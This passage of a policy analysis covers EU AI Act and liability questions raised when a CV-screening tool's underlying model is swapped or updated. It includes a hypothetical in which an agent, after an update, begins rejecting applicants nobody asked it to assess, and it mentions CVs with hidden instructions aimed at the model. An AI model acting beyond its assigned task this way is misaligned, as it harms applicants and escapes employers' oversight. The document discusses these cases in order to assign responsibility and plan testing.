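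The main weakness of such a plan is that its tests cover only the problems its author thought of. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's standard tests because none of them measured flattery. A plan written in 2027 could likewise miss a fault that first appears in 2029 models. The vendor can reduce the chance of this by having recruiters read a sample of the new model's answers and by treating any new kind of risk as outside the plan, even if every score is within the limits. Schnurr applies a similar condition to learning systems, whose changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

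### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with such plans than EU regulators. Since December 2022, Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a medical device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

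The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

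If a change fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application.

The FDA authorised one of the first such plans in February 2020, before Section 515C existed, for Caption Health's software that guides users in taking ultrasound images of the heart. It has since authorised plans for dozens of AI devices. Most examples in the guidance involve manufacturers that control their own models, such as one that retrains patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms.

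A vendor that builds on another company's model would find the FDA's format harder to use. It cannot describe how that company will collect data for a future model or train it, so its plan would have to rely almost entirely on performance tests. The FDA also reviews the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. Under the AI Act, a notified body could do the same for a medical device, but the vendor of a hiring tool approves its own plan, and a regulator may first read it after something has gone wrong. That gives the vendor an incentive to write a plan that allows a wide range of changes.

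### A plan for the screening tool

A plan for the CV-screening tool might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, because the Act does not set any.

| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | A later general-purpose model from the same developer; rewording of the scoring instructions to suit it; a new cut-off that keeps the shortlist about the same length |
| Changes outside the plan | Use for promotions; video or other new inputs; removing the recruiter's review; any new kind of risk |
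| Tests | Past and fictitious applications with enough people from each group; CVs with hidden instructions, missing pages or security-related work; checks of the answer format |
| Limits | Overall accuracy of at least 90%; evidence that no group's accuracy has fallen by more than 2 percentage points since the original assessment; no missing score treated as a zero |
| Release | Sign-off by a named person; an updated file; notice to employers, including those that feed the scores into other systems |
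| Way back | Old model, instructions and cut-off kept ready for at least 30 days; a return to them if monitoring finds a breach of the limits |

The model swap in the worked example, which raised overall accuracy to 92% but cut group B's to 86%, would fail under this plan. The vendor could rewrite the instructions and test again, or try a different model. It should keep some applications in reserve for a final test, because instructions adjusted repeatedly to suit one set of applications may do worse on others. Seeking a new conformity assessment instead might not help, since the tool might not pass with that error rate for group B.

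The limits refer to the original assessment so that small declines can't add up unnoticed.

A rollback has to restore the old instructions and cut-off as well as the old model. If the vendor restored the old model but kept instructions written for the new one, the tool would be running a combination that nobody had tested. The vendor also needs to switch well before the old model is retired, because it can't roll back after that.

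### Pinned versions and moving names

A vendor that calls a general model name instead of a pinned version can get two new models within four months. Google's release notes for the Gemini API show that "gemini-flash-latest" switched to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. Google Cloud also offers "auto-updated aliases", which move to each new stable version.

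A version number in a name doesn't guarantee that the model is pinned. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. On 8 October it deprecated the model and began redirecting requests for "gemini-3.7-flash" to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A vendor that had chosen the numbered name would have had a different model after eight weeks. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* had defined a shutdown as turning a model off completely, so that its address stopped working.

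For a high-risk system, automatic rerouting can be worse than a shutdown. A shutdown stops the tool, so the vendor finds out immediately, but if the provider reroutes the tool's requests, the tool keeps ranking applicants with a model the vendor may never have tested. The vendor should therefore check the version identifier in each response, where the provider supplies one, and have the tool stop scoring if the identifier changes.

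A hospital, however, might reasonably prefer an untested successor to no system at all, so it needs to test a backup model in advance.

### Notice and retirement terms

In late 2026 the main providers offered quite different terms. The Microsoft terms in the table date from May.

| | Minimum notice of retirement | How long a version lasts | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | No stated minimum | They fail |
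| Anthropic | 60 days | At least a year for most current models, according to its tentative dates | They fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | No general minimum in the release notes | No stated minimum | They fail or go to a newer model |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days; 30 for previews | Normally 18 months, sometimes 12 | They fail, unless Microsoft has upgraded the customer |

Six months' notice would be enough for the vendor of a screening tool to test a replacement and update its file. However, OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, and its deprecation list shows that some models get less notice. GPT-5 got six months, but on 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027. A developer on OpenAI's community forum objected that this was "without required notice".

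The terms can also change. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* set a general notice period of at least six months. By December 2026, Anthropic promised only 60 days in *Model deprecations*, and it gave customers of Claude Opus 4.5 exactly that. A vendor that planned six months of testing in 2025 would have lost four of them without any change to the model.

Google's notice has varied the most. It announced the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash more than three months ahead, but the release notes record the deprecation of Gemini 3.7 Flash and the rerouting of its requests on the same day. On 18 September 2026 Google assured existing users that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available "until further notice". The further notice came on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. From 1 December,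 requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google has also announced that it will reroute Gemini 4 Argon, which it released in October, from 15 December. That gives customers two weeks' notice. (Previews also get at least two weeks, according to a reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung, in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, on Google's developer forum.)

Microsoft is more predictable. When it launches a generally available model, it sets a retirement date 18 months away, and customers can usually test the replacement about 90 days before the old model retires. With a standard deployment, a customer can choose to upgrade when a new default version appears, only when the current version retires, or never, in which case the deployment stops working at that point. The last option is the safest for the screening tool. Microsoft does not extend retirement dates and may bring them forward if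 a model has security or compliance problems.

A vendor should check the retirement dates set by the company that serves the model. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026 for standard deployments and upgraded customers to GPT-5.1, while OpenAI planned to keep the same version until January 2027. Microsoft expected to serve fine-tuned copies of that version until October 2027, whereas OpenAI ends them with the base model. Anthropic warns that Amazon Bedrock and Google's own hosting service set their own dates for Claude models, and that customers on cloud platforms should not rely on an email from Anthropic.

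### What pinning can and cannot do

Pinning lets a vendor test before it switches, but only delays the switch. If a vendor starts building on a model the day it appears in Microsoft's service and takes six months to finish the tool and its conformity assessment, it has a year left before Microsoft retires the model. Six months into that year, Microsoft stops offering the model to new customers, and it treats each subscription as a separate customer. A vendor that opens a separate subscription for every employer could then no longer give new employers the version it had assessed.

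Even when a vendor pins a model, the provider may change the API or testing tools around it. In its API version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings for every model, so a vendor that relied on them must also pin the API version. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of Evals, its product for testing models, for 30 November 2026. A vendor that had stored its test cases and results only there could have lost them just as it needed to compare an old model with a new one.

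Vendors that fine-tune models may be unable to repeat the training on a successor. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI's existing customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform, though they can use their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. A vendor would then have to reproduce the model's behaviour through instructions or move to another company, and either would be a larger change than an ordinary version swap.

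**Downloadable models.** A vendor that runs a downloaded model itself can keep the same version indefinitely if it controls the hardware and keeps the same numerical precision and supporting software. Microsoft's retirement schedule also covers partner and community models, so an open model used through Foundry still has a retirement date, although the vendor can run a copy elsewhere.

**Drawbacks of an old version.** A vendor that stays on an old model version does not get later improvements. Anthropic classes some older models as "legacy", meaning they no longer receive updates. If applicants find a hidden instruction that works on the old model, the developer may fix this only in its newest model. The vendor could strip hidden text before passing a CV to the model, but it would have to find and fix each new trick itself. Such tricks are easier to find if the model is openly available,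 because an applicant can download it and test different CVs on it.

Old models can also be less fair. A vendor that had pinned GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in Gao and colleagues' hiring experiment, would have kept a preference for White-sounding names that none of the newer models significantly showed. Pinning is most useful when it gives the vendor time to test. Avoiding paperwork is a poor main reason to stay on a version for as long as possible.

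### How many applications to test

The best way to compare two versions is to run both on the same applications. If the new version is equally accurate, negative and positive flips should be about equally common, like heads and tails. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from this:

test statistic = (negative flips − positive flips)² / (negative flips + positive flips)

With a reasonable number of flips, a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce a result this large less than 5% of the time.

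The vendor also needs enough applications to have a good chance of noticing a real change. This chance is called the test's power, and 80% is a common target. The number of applications required is approximately

n = (1.96 × √f + 0.84 × √(f − d²))² / d²

where f is the share of decisions that flip in either direction and d is the change in accuracy. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power.

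In the worked example, 3% of all decisions are negative flips and 5% are positive flips, so f is 0.08 and d is 0.02. The formula gives about 1,570 applications. For group B, suppose 6% of decisions are negative flips and 2% are positive. Then f is again 0.08, but d is 0.04, the fall from 90% to 86%. The vendor needs only about 390 applications from group B to detect this, because the change is twice as large.

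However, group B makes up only a tenth of applicants, so a random sample would need about 3,900 applications to include 390 from that group. A vendor that tested 1,570 could probably confirm that the tool had improved overall, but its sample would include only about 157 people from group B, so it would be more likely than not to miss the decline. The vendor can avoid this by sampling each group separately.

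| Change the vendor wants to detect | Applications needed |
|---|---|
| Overall rise from 90% to 92% | About 1,570 |
| Group B's fall from 90% to 86% | About 390 from group B |
| The same fall, with a stricter threshold because the vendor is testing ten groups | About 660 from group B |
| A fall of 0.8 percentage points in group B | About 9,800 from group B |

All four rows assume that 8% of decisions flip. The third row accounts for the risk of false alarms. If a vendor tests ten groups separately at the 5% level and nothing has really changed, it has up to about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" change. Requiring significance at 0.5% for each group lowers that chance to about 5%.

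The last row shows why a series of small updates is hard to monitor. A vendor would need almost 10,000 people from group B to detect one fall of 0.8 points, but only about 730 to detect the total fall of 4 points after five such updates, even if 15% of decisions had flipped by then.

Failing to find a decline doesn't prove that there is none, so the vendor has to show that group B's accuracy has not fallen by more than 2 points, the limit in its plan. If the true accuracy is unchanged and 8% of decisions flip, this again takes about 1,570 applications, but all of them must come from group B.

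**Finding the right answers.** A vendor that doesn't know which past decisions were correct needs to have only some of the applications judged, because McNemar's test ignores every case on which the two versions agree. If the tool makes yes-or-no decisions, the vendor can run both versions on 3,900 applications and have experienced recruiters judge only the 310 or so where the decision changed. About 31 of these would come from group B. The recruiters shouldn't know which version made which decision. Their own prejudices could still affect the result, so it would help to have at least two people judge each CV independently.

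This method measures only the change in accuracy between versions. The vendor has to declare the system's actual accuracy in its instructions for use, and to measure it, recruiters would also need to judge a sample of the cases where the versions agree.

The vendor must also know who belongs to group B. If the group is an age band, the vendor may be able to work this out from the application. Data on ethnicity or disability have special protection in EU law. Article 4a, which the 2026 Omnibus added to the Act, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

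This makes it difficult to keep one set of real applications for comparing versions over many years. Fictitious CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, like those in Gao and colleagues' experiment, avoid this problem. A vendor can use them to test whether a new version treats names differently, but they may not contain the unusual careers and formatting of real applications. A vendor would therefore benefit from keeping a permanent fictitious set and collecting a fresh set of real applications for each major change.

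### Monitoring after the switch

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check whether it still complies. The provider must follow a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan by February 2026. The 2026 Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. The Annex III rules start to apply three months later, so providers that want to launch on time will have to draft their plans before the guidance is available.

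Monitoring live applications is a slow way to detect a loss of accuracy. After a swap, the old and new versions have scored different people, so the vendor can't use a paired test. Detecting group B's fall from 90% to 86% would then take about 1,035 people from group B for each version, compared with 390 scored by both. If 200 of the tool's 2,000 weekly applications come from group B, collecting enough new cases would take more than five weeks. Recruiters would also have to judge every case, because the vendor could no longer pick out those on which the two versions disagree.

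The vendor can get an earlier warning by tracking how many CVs return no score, what share of each group reaches the shortlist, and how often recruiters overrule the tool. These figures don't measure accuracy, and a change in who applies could affect all of them. But a sudden jump on the day of a model update would be a good reason to investigate.

A fixed set of test CVs is the simplest way to notice an unannounced change. Suppose the vendor runs the same 300 fictitious CVs through the tool every night. Because the model's outputs vary slightly, perhaps three decisions differ from the night before. If the provider reroutes the tool to another model and 8% of decisions flip, 24 will differ. The vendor would know by the next morning that something had changed, though not whether the tool had become better or worse. It could then pause scoring and run the full test. If the provider still offered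 the old version under another name, the vendor could use that in the meantime. Otherwise, recruiters would have to read the CVs themselves until the vendor finished testing.

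## Who is responsible to the regulator after a change

If a model update makes the screening tool less accurate for group B, the vendor normally has to fix the tool and answer to the authorities, even if the model provider caused the problem. The Act makes the system provider responsible for the whole high-risk system, and its definition of "downstream provider" expressly includes companies that integrate another company's model. The model provider answers to the Commission for its duties under Chapter V, but not for how the tool ranks applicants.

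### How somebody else becomes the provider

Article 25(1), as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, makes a distributor, importer, deployer or "other third-party" the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following to a system already on the market or in use:

- **Rebranding:** it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- **Substantial modification:** it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
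- **Change of purpose:** it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A recruitment agency that sells the screening tool under its own brand therefore becomes the provider, even if it doesn't change the software. The agency and the vendor can agree to divide the obligations differently, but Article 25(1) mentions such agreements only for rebranding. An employer that substantially modifies the tool could pay the vendor to do the new conformity assessment, but the employer would still be responsible for it.

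Under the amended Article 25(2), the original provider is then no longer the provider of "that specific AI system". It must help the new provider by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the original provider may not know that there is a new one, because, as Schnurr points out in the CERRE paper on evolving systems, the Act does not seem to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

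The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The maker of a general office assistant can use this opt-out, but the screening tool's vendor can't, because the tool is already high-risk.

On a literal reading, the opt-out makes all of Article 25(2) inapplicable, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. The assistant's maker would then remain a provider alongside the firm that repurposed its product, and would be worse off for having prohibited high-risk uses. Lawmakers can hardly have intended this, and the opt-out mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation. Schnurr raises the practical questions of where the prohibition must appear and whether the original provider must back it up with technical safeguards.

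### Changes by the vendor or an employer

Article 25 works well for some changes and badly for others.

| Change | Provider afterwards |
|---|---|
| The vendor swaps the model | The vendor |
| The model provider updates the model and the vendor does nothing | Almost always the vendor |
| An employer fine-tunes the model in its copy of the tool | The employer if this substantially modifies the tool, otherwise the vendor |
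| A firm turns a general assistant into a hiring tool | The firm |
| An AI agent starts ranking applicants although nobody gave it that task | Unclear, at least until the employer finds out and lets it continue |

When the vendor swaps the model, it remains the provider, because Article 25(1) applies only to other parties. It has to reassess the tool if the swap is a substantial modification. A reseller that installs a different model on its own initiative could become the provider of the copies it changes.

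Suppose a supermarket chain fine-tunes the tool's model on its managers' past hiring decisions, and the tool becomes less accurate for group B. If the vendor's assessment did not plan for this change, the chain has substantially modified the tool and becomes its provider. The chain then needs its own technical documentation, quality management system and conformity assessment. The vendor must help the chain, and remains the provider of the copies other employers use. Any update the vendor later makes to the chain's copy will affect the chain much as a model provider's update affects the vendor.

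If the vendor had offered fine-tuning as a feature and assessed it within set limits, the chain would have remained a deployer as long as it stayed within them. Schnurr observes that the scope of the first assessment therefore determines how reassessment work is divided along the value chain. A vendor with a narrow assessment leaves more of this work to its customers, who are usually less able to do it. Employers should ask which changes the assessment covers before they buy the tool.

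A customer also should not become a provider by adjusting ordinary settings the vendor supplied, such as the scoring weights and the cut-off, in a way the instructions allow. The vendor should assess the tool across the range of settings it permits.

### Updates by the model provider

If the model provider updates the model and the vendor does nothing, it may seem natural to hold the model provider responsible. The legal argument would go like this:

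1. The model provider is a third party under Article 25(1).
2. The model is part of the screening tool, so the update changed the tool.
3. The change was a substantial modification.
4. The model provider made that modification.
5. The model provider has therefore become the provider of the tool, and the vendor no longer is.

A company that supplies an AI model probably counts as an "other third-party". The term is broad, and Article 25(4) uses "third party" for companies that supply AI models. Nothing in the article prevents a company from being a supplier at one time and a modifier at another, though a possible objection is that Recital 88, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, describes suppliers as helping the provider of the high-risk system, not replacing it.

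The next two premises can also be true, since even an update that the vendor did not choose can substantially modify the tool.

The argument fails at the fourth premise. The test in Article 3(23) is only whether a system has changed, whereas Article 25(1) applies to somebody who makes "a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system". The model provider changed its own model, for all customers at once, and may never have heard of the screening tool. The vendor connected the tool to that model and may have chosen a name that always points to the latest version. The point about the name is weaker if the vendor chose a numbered version and the model provider rerouted the vendor's requests. Even then, the model provider was managing its own service, not working on a hiring tool.

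The argument's consequences are another reason to reject it. A developer whose model was used in 500 hiring tools could become the provider of all 500 at once. It would have to document and assess products whose instructions and cut-offs it had never seen. The vendors would have to cooperate with the developer but would no longer be providers, even though they are the ones who can rewrite the instructions or pause the tools.

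There may be exceptions, for example if the developer maintains a version of the model for this one vendor and, without being asked, retrains it to penalise career gaps. The developer then knows that it is changing a hiring tool, so it is much more plausible that the developer has made the modification. If the vendor had ordered the retraining, the modification would be the vendor's.

The vendor usually has to answer to the regulator for a change it neither made nor knew about. This is harsh, but an authority deciding on a fine must consider how far the vendor was responsible and whether it was negligent. A vendor that had pinned the model version and tested the tool every night would have a good defence. A vendor can also complain to the AI Office under Article 89 if it believes the model provider has broken the Act, but it still has to fix the tool.

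### General assistants

Schnurr describes a company that licenses a chat assistant and builds a CV-ranking tool on it through an API. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the assistant a purpose listed in Annex III, even though it hasn't altered the assistant technically.

If the assistant's maker later replaces the model, this company is in the same position as the screening tool's vendor after an update it did not choose, but it may get less help. Under the preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 85*, providers of general-purpose AI systems should cooperate closely with providers of high-risk systems unless the Act provides otherwise, as it does in the Article 25(2) opt-out. Article 25(4), on written agreements with suppliers, has no matching opt-out. Schnurr considers it unclear whether the maker could still owe assistance under that paragraph,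 an obligation that would leave the opt-out with very little value.

A change of purpose is harder to identify when nobody builds a separate tool. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives the assistant to all its employees. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use it to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. University teachers might use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the answers by hand. If all these uses counted as a change of purpose, a great many employers and universities would become providers of high-risk systems.

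Schnurr proposes considering how much the assistant contributes to the high-risk decision. On that view, drafting exam questions should usually be harmless. But if a manager relies on the assistant's comparison to choose five of 200 applicants for interview, the assistant does much the same job as the screening tool.

It should also matter whether the organisation has adopted the use. An HR manual that instructs staff to use the assistant to compare candidates is better evidence of a new purpose than one recruiter's habit of doing so. But an employer that knows about a widespread habit should not be able to avoid responsibility by leaving it out of the manual.

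Sometimes the assistant's maker is responsible from the start. If the maker markets the assistant for almost any use without consistently excluding hiring, the Commission's draft guidelines would already treat the assistant as high-risk. A company that used it for hiring would then be only a deployer.

### Agents with no assigned purpose

Suppose an employer gives an AI agent access to its recruitment inbox and asks it to keep the backlog under control. For months the agent labels emails and answers simple questions. Then the agent's maker installs a more capable model, and the agent starts ranking applicants and rejecting the weakest, although nobody asked it to.

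A change of intended purpose makes the employer or another company the provider only if that company made the change. The agent can't be a provider, because it is not a person or an organisation. Schnurr concludes that the rule is not well suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. CERRE (2025) similarly argues that agents don't fit neatly into either of the Act's categories, high-risk systems and GPAI models, and that much of their risk depends on how organisations deploy them.

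The employer chose the goal and gave the agent access to applicants' emails, but it asked for a smaller backlog, not for rejections. If it discovers the rejections and lets them continue, it has in effect adopted the new purpose and should become the provider. The period before it finds out is harder to judge. If only actual knowledge counted, an employer could avoid the provider role by never checking what its agent was doing, so a regulator should ask what reasonable supervision would have revealed.

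The case for holding the agent's maker responsible is stronger if the maker sold the agent for all kinds of office work without excluding hiring. Even if it did exclude hiring, it could have required a person to approve any message that rejects an applicant. It could also have tested whether the new model performed tasks that the old one had not.

Testing the model alone might not have revealed the problem. Many agents consist of several smaller agents, each with its own model, and Schnurr notes that their interaction can produce new behaviour. An update to the part that reads emails might change what another part writes and sends. Somebody therefore has to test the whole agent, and usually only its maker can do so before release.

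### Duties after someone finds a fault

Employers will often notice a problem first. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to believe a high-risk system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

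Once the vendor has reason to think that the tool does not comply, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool immediately. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its authorised representative. If the tool presents a risk, the vendor must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities and any notified body that certified the tool.

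Article 20 does not require a vendor that traces a fault to a model update to tell the model provider. The vendor could fix its own tool and comply fully, while other vendors using the same model would have to discover the fault for themselves.

Serious incidents also require a report under Article 73. A slightly less accurate shortlist would not normally qualify, but unlawful discrimination could. The vendor must report as soon as it has established that a link between the tool and the incident is reasonably likely, and at the latest:

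- 2 days after a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure comes to light
- 10 days after it learns of a death
- 15 days after it learns of any other serious incident

The 15-day reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. An employer that waits ten days before contacting the vendor may leave the vendor only five days to report.

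When the vendor investigates, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This can conflict with the need to stop the harm quickly. The safest course is to suspend scoring, save the affected applications, outputs, settings and version identifiers, inform the authorities, and only then restore the old model. The vendor usually can't save the new model, so if the model provider replaces it, the fault may be impossible to reproduce outside that company.

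Logs can help show whether an update caused the fault, and deployers must keep them for at least six months (Teichmann, 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*). If nobody notices the fault until eight months after the update, the employer may already have deleted the scores from before it. Keeping logs for longer would help investigators, but Teichmann notes a tension with data protection law, which requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold.

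### Which authority acts

The amended Article 75(1), reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for most AI systems that come from the same company or corporate group as their model. This responsibility also covers systems that are part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. National authorities supervise most other systems.

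| High-risk system | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| The vendor's screening tool, built on another company's model | National authority |
| A hiring product that a model developer builds on its own model | AI Office |
| A hiring tool integrated into a very large platform such as LinkedIn | AI Office, whoever made the model |
| A medical device that contains its manufacturer's own GPAI model | National authority |
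| A system for critical infrastructure or the courts, built on its provider's own model | National authority |

Some systems that banks, police forces and border authorities provide also stay with national supervisors.

Replacing the model can therefore change which regulator supervises the product. If a model developer replaced its own model in its hiring product with a competitor's, supervision would normally pass from the AI Office to a national authority. Supervision would pass the other way if the developer bought the screening tool's vendor. The amended article has no rule on what happens to an investigation already under way.

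The AI Office is responsible for providers, and for deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider. An employer that buys a developer's hiring product still answers to its national authority, while the developer answers to the AI Office. A national authority that suspects the developer of breaking the Act can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

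Incident reports also go to different authorities. The screening tool's vendor reports to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. A provider that the AI Office supervises reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based. If such a provider had its representative in Ireland and its tool discriminated against applicants in Poland, the Irish authority would receive the report. The Polish authority might have to rely on the employer to inform it.

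A national authority investigating the screening tool may need information that only the model provider has. If it can't get this information despite all appropriate efforts, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access. Within 30 days, the AI Office must supply the information it considers relevant. In discrimination cases, the amended Article 77 also lets an equality body obtain documents through the market surveillance authority.

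Even with access to information about the model, the national authority can order the vendor to fix or withdraw the tool but can't use the rules for high-risk systems to order the model provider to reverse an update. The AI Office can act against the model provider, but only if the update breaches the rules for models. An update that complies with those rules could still force dozens of vendors to suspend their products.

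National authorities may also disagree about the same update. One might treat it as a substantial modification of a hiring tool and another as routine maintenance. Under the EU's data protection law, a board of national regulators can settle disputes between authorities with binding decisions. The European AI Board has more limited powers, as Teichmann notes, so consistency will depend largely on coordination and on the Commission's guidelines.

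### Principles for dividing responsibility

Teichmann proposes giving a company more responsibility if it controls the AI's design or operation, can foresee the harm, profits from the AI, or has the means to prevent the harm.

When a model update makes the screening tool worse for group B, these principles do not all place responsibility on the same company. The model provider controlled the update and its date, though the vendor had some control over which version it used. The vendor could more easily foresee discrimination because it knew that its tool ranked applicants. The model provider could retrain the model, but the vendor and the employer had the job applications needed to discover the fault. Benefit does little to distinguish the three companies, since they all gain from the tool.

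Teichmann concludes that the framework overburdens no company and lets none escape responsibility by blaming another. That seems too optimistic, because the principles can conflict and Teichmann does not rank them. They are more useful for assigning particular tasks. Teichmann suggests resolving disputes between a company that fine-tunes a model and the original developer by asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and can address the problem. By that test, the model provider should announce the update, the vendor should test the tool with it, and the employer should stop using the tool if something goes wrong. The Act clearly assigns the last two tasks, but not the announcement.

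The benefit principle offers a good reason not to place all duties on one party. Teichmann argues that if only providers had obligations, deployers might use AI recklessly because the provider had certified it. Vendors could likewise become careless about testing new versions if the model provider had to answer for every result.

CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a summary of Schnurr's two papers, also proposes assigning responsibility to the companies best placed to manage risk. But it would base their obligations on existing contracts, and the two aims conflict when a vendor gets its model through a cloud host.

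### Whether model providers should have more duties

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained little about companies further up the value chain. Engler and Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, criticised it for assuming that one company places a system on the market and is accountable for it, although real value chains take many forms. The final Act added duties for model providers, but one provider at a time is still usually responsible for a high-risk system as a whole.

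Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare three ways of dealing with companies that modify other developers' models.

| Approach | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the companies that modify models | Reaches those who make the risky change | They are numerous and varied, and may know too little about the original model |
| Require the original developers to limit the risks of modification | Developers are fewer and generally have more resources | They can't predict every modification and may become too restrictive |
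| Rely on tort law and voluntary guidance | Keeps regulation narrow | May not reduce the risks enough |

They recommend voluntary guidance for both the original developers and the companies that modify their models, along with some requirements for the original developers. They also recommend that regulators be ready to impose targeted duties on modifying companies that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

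Williams and colleagues are mainly concerned with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and with customers who undo a developer's safeguards. Much of their reasoning also applies to the screening tool, even though there the developer causes the problem by making a change that invalidates the vendor's testing. Neither company can manage the risk alone if the vendor can't see inside the model and the developer can't see how the vendor uses it.

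One argument for giving model providers more duties is that some information can come only from them. If 500 hiring tools use the same model, one announcement from the provider allows all 500 vendors to test their tools before an update. Without it, each vendor may need weeks to discover the same fault, and thousands of applicants could be affected in the meantime.

One argument against making model providers responsible is that they can't test every update on nurses, warehouse staff, borrowers and patients in every product that uses their models. Schnurr also warns that suppliers may stop serving high-risk systems if they find their duties uncertain or excessive, which would be especially harmful in fields such as medicine. A provider could prohibit hiring and medical uses in its terms, leaving vendors with fewer and perhaps worse models to choose from.

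In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) raise the more fundamental objection that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation because their many uses have little in common. Rules that cover all these uses must therefore rely on technical properties such as size or training compute, which are often poor indicators of harm. They call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would instead regulate uses and their effects, along the whole chain that contributes to a risk.

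This is a good argument against making model providers responsible for the fairness of every hiring tool, but a much weaker one against duties that are useful whatever the model is used for. A model provider would not need to know anything about recruitment to announce updates in advance, identify the exact version in every response, keep the old version available while customers test the new one, or help find the cause when a vendor reports a fault.

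Such duties would require a provider to run two versions of its model at once, which takes extra computing capacity. A provider may also have to fix a dangerous security flaw without waiting for its customers. The overlap would therefore need a time limit and an exception for emergencies. Vendors would still have to test their own tools, but they could do so before the new model ranked any applicants.

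## Who is liable for harm after a change

An authority can fine a vendor and make it fix its tool, but neither compensates the people the tool has harmed. They have to claim under other laws, which use different tests, so a vendor that has met all its duties under the AI Act may still owe damages to an injured patient.

For physical injuries, the most important of these laws is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024). It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly covers software, including software used over the internet, and treats AI system providers as manufacturers.

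### When the new rules apply

The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text used "after 9 December", and the 1985 directive covered only products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this by changing the date.

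Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. The law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

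If a country misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law, patients there normally can't enforce the directive directly against a company. They have to rely on the country's existing law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

A tool launched before the cut-off date can come under the new rules later. According to the directive's preamble, a product substantially modified by a software update counts as newly made available when the modification happens. The directive takes its definition of substantial modification from product safety law where that law has one. Which liability rules apply to an old tool could therefore also depend on how the uncertain word "affects" in the AI Act is interpreted. A substantial modification also restarts the period, usually ten years, within which injured people can claim.

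### Components, control and later defects

The directive's definition of a component includes intangible items and digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions. The directive doesn't mention AI models, but a model accessed through an API fits this description well. If a defective component makes a product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a vendor that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for its defects.

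Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they launched the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from any of the following and is within their control:

- software, including updates
- a connected digital service
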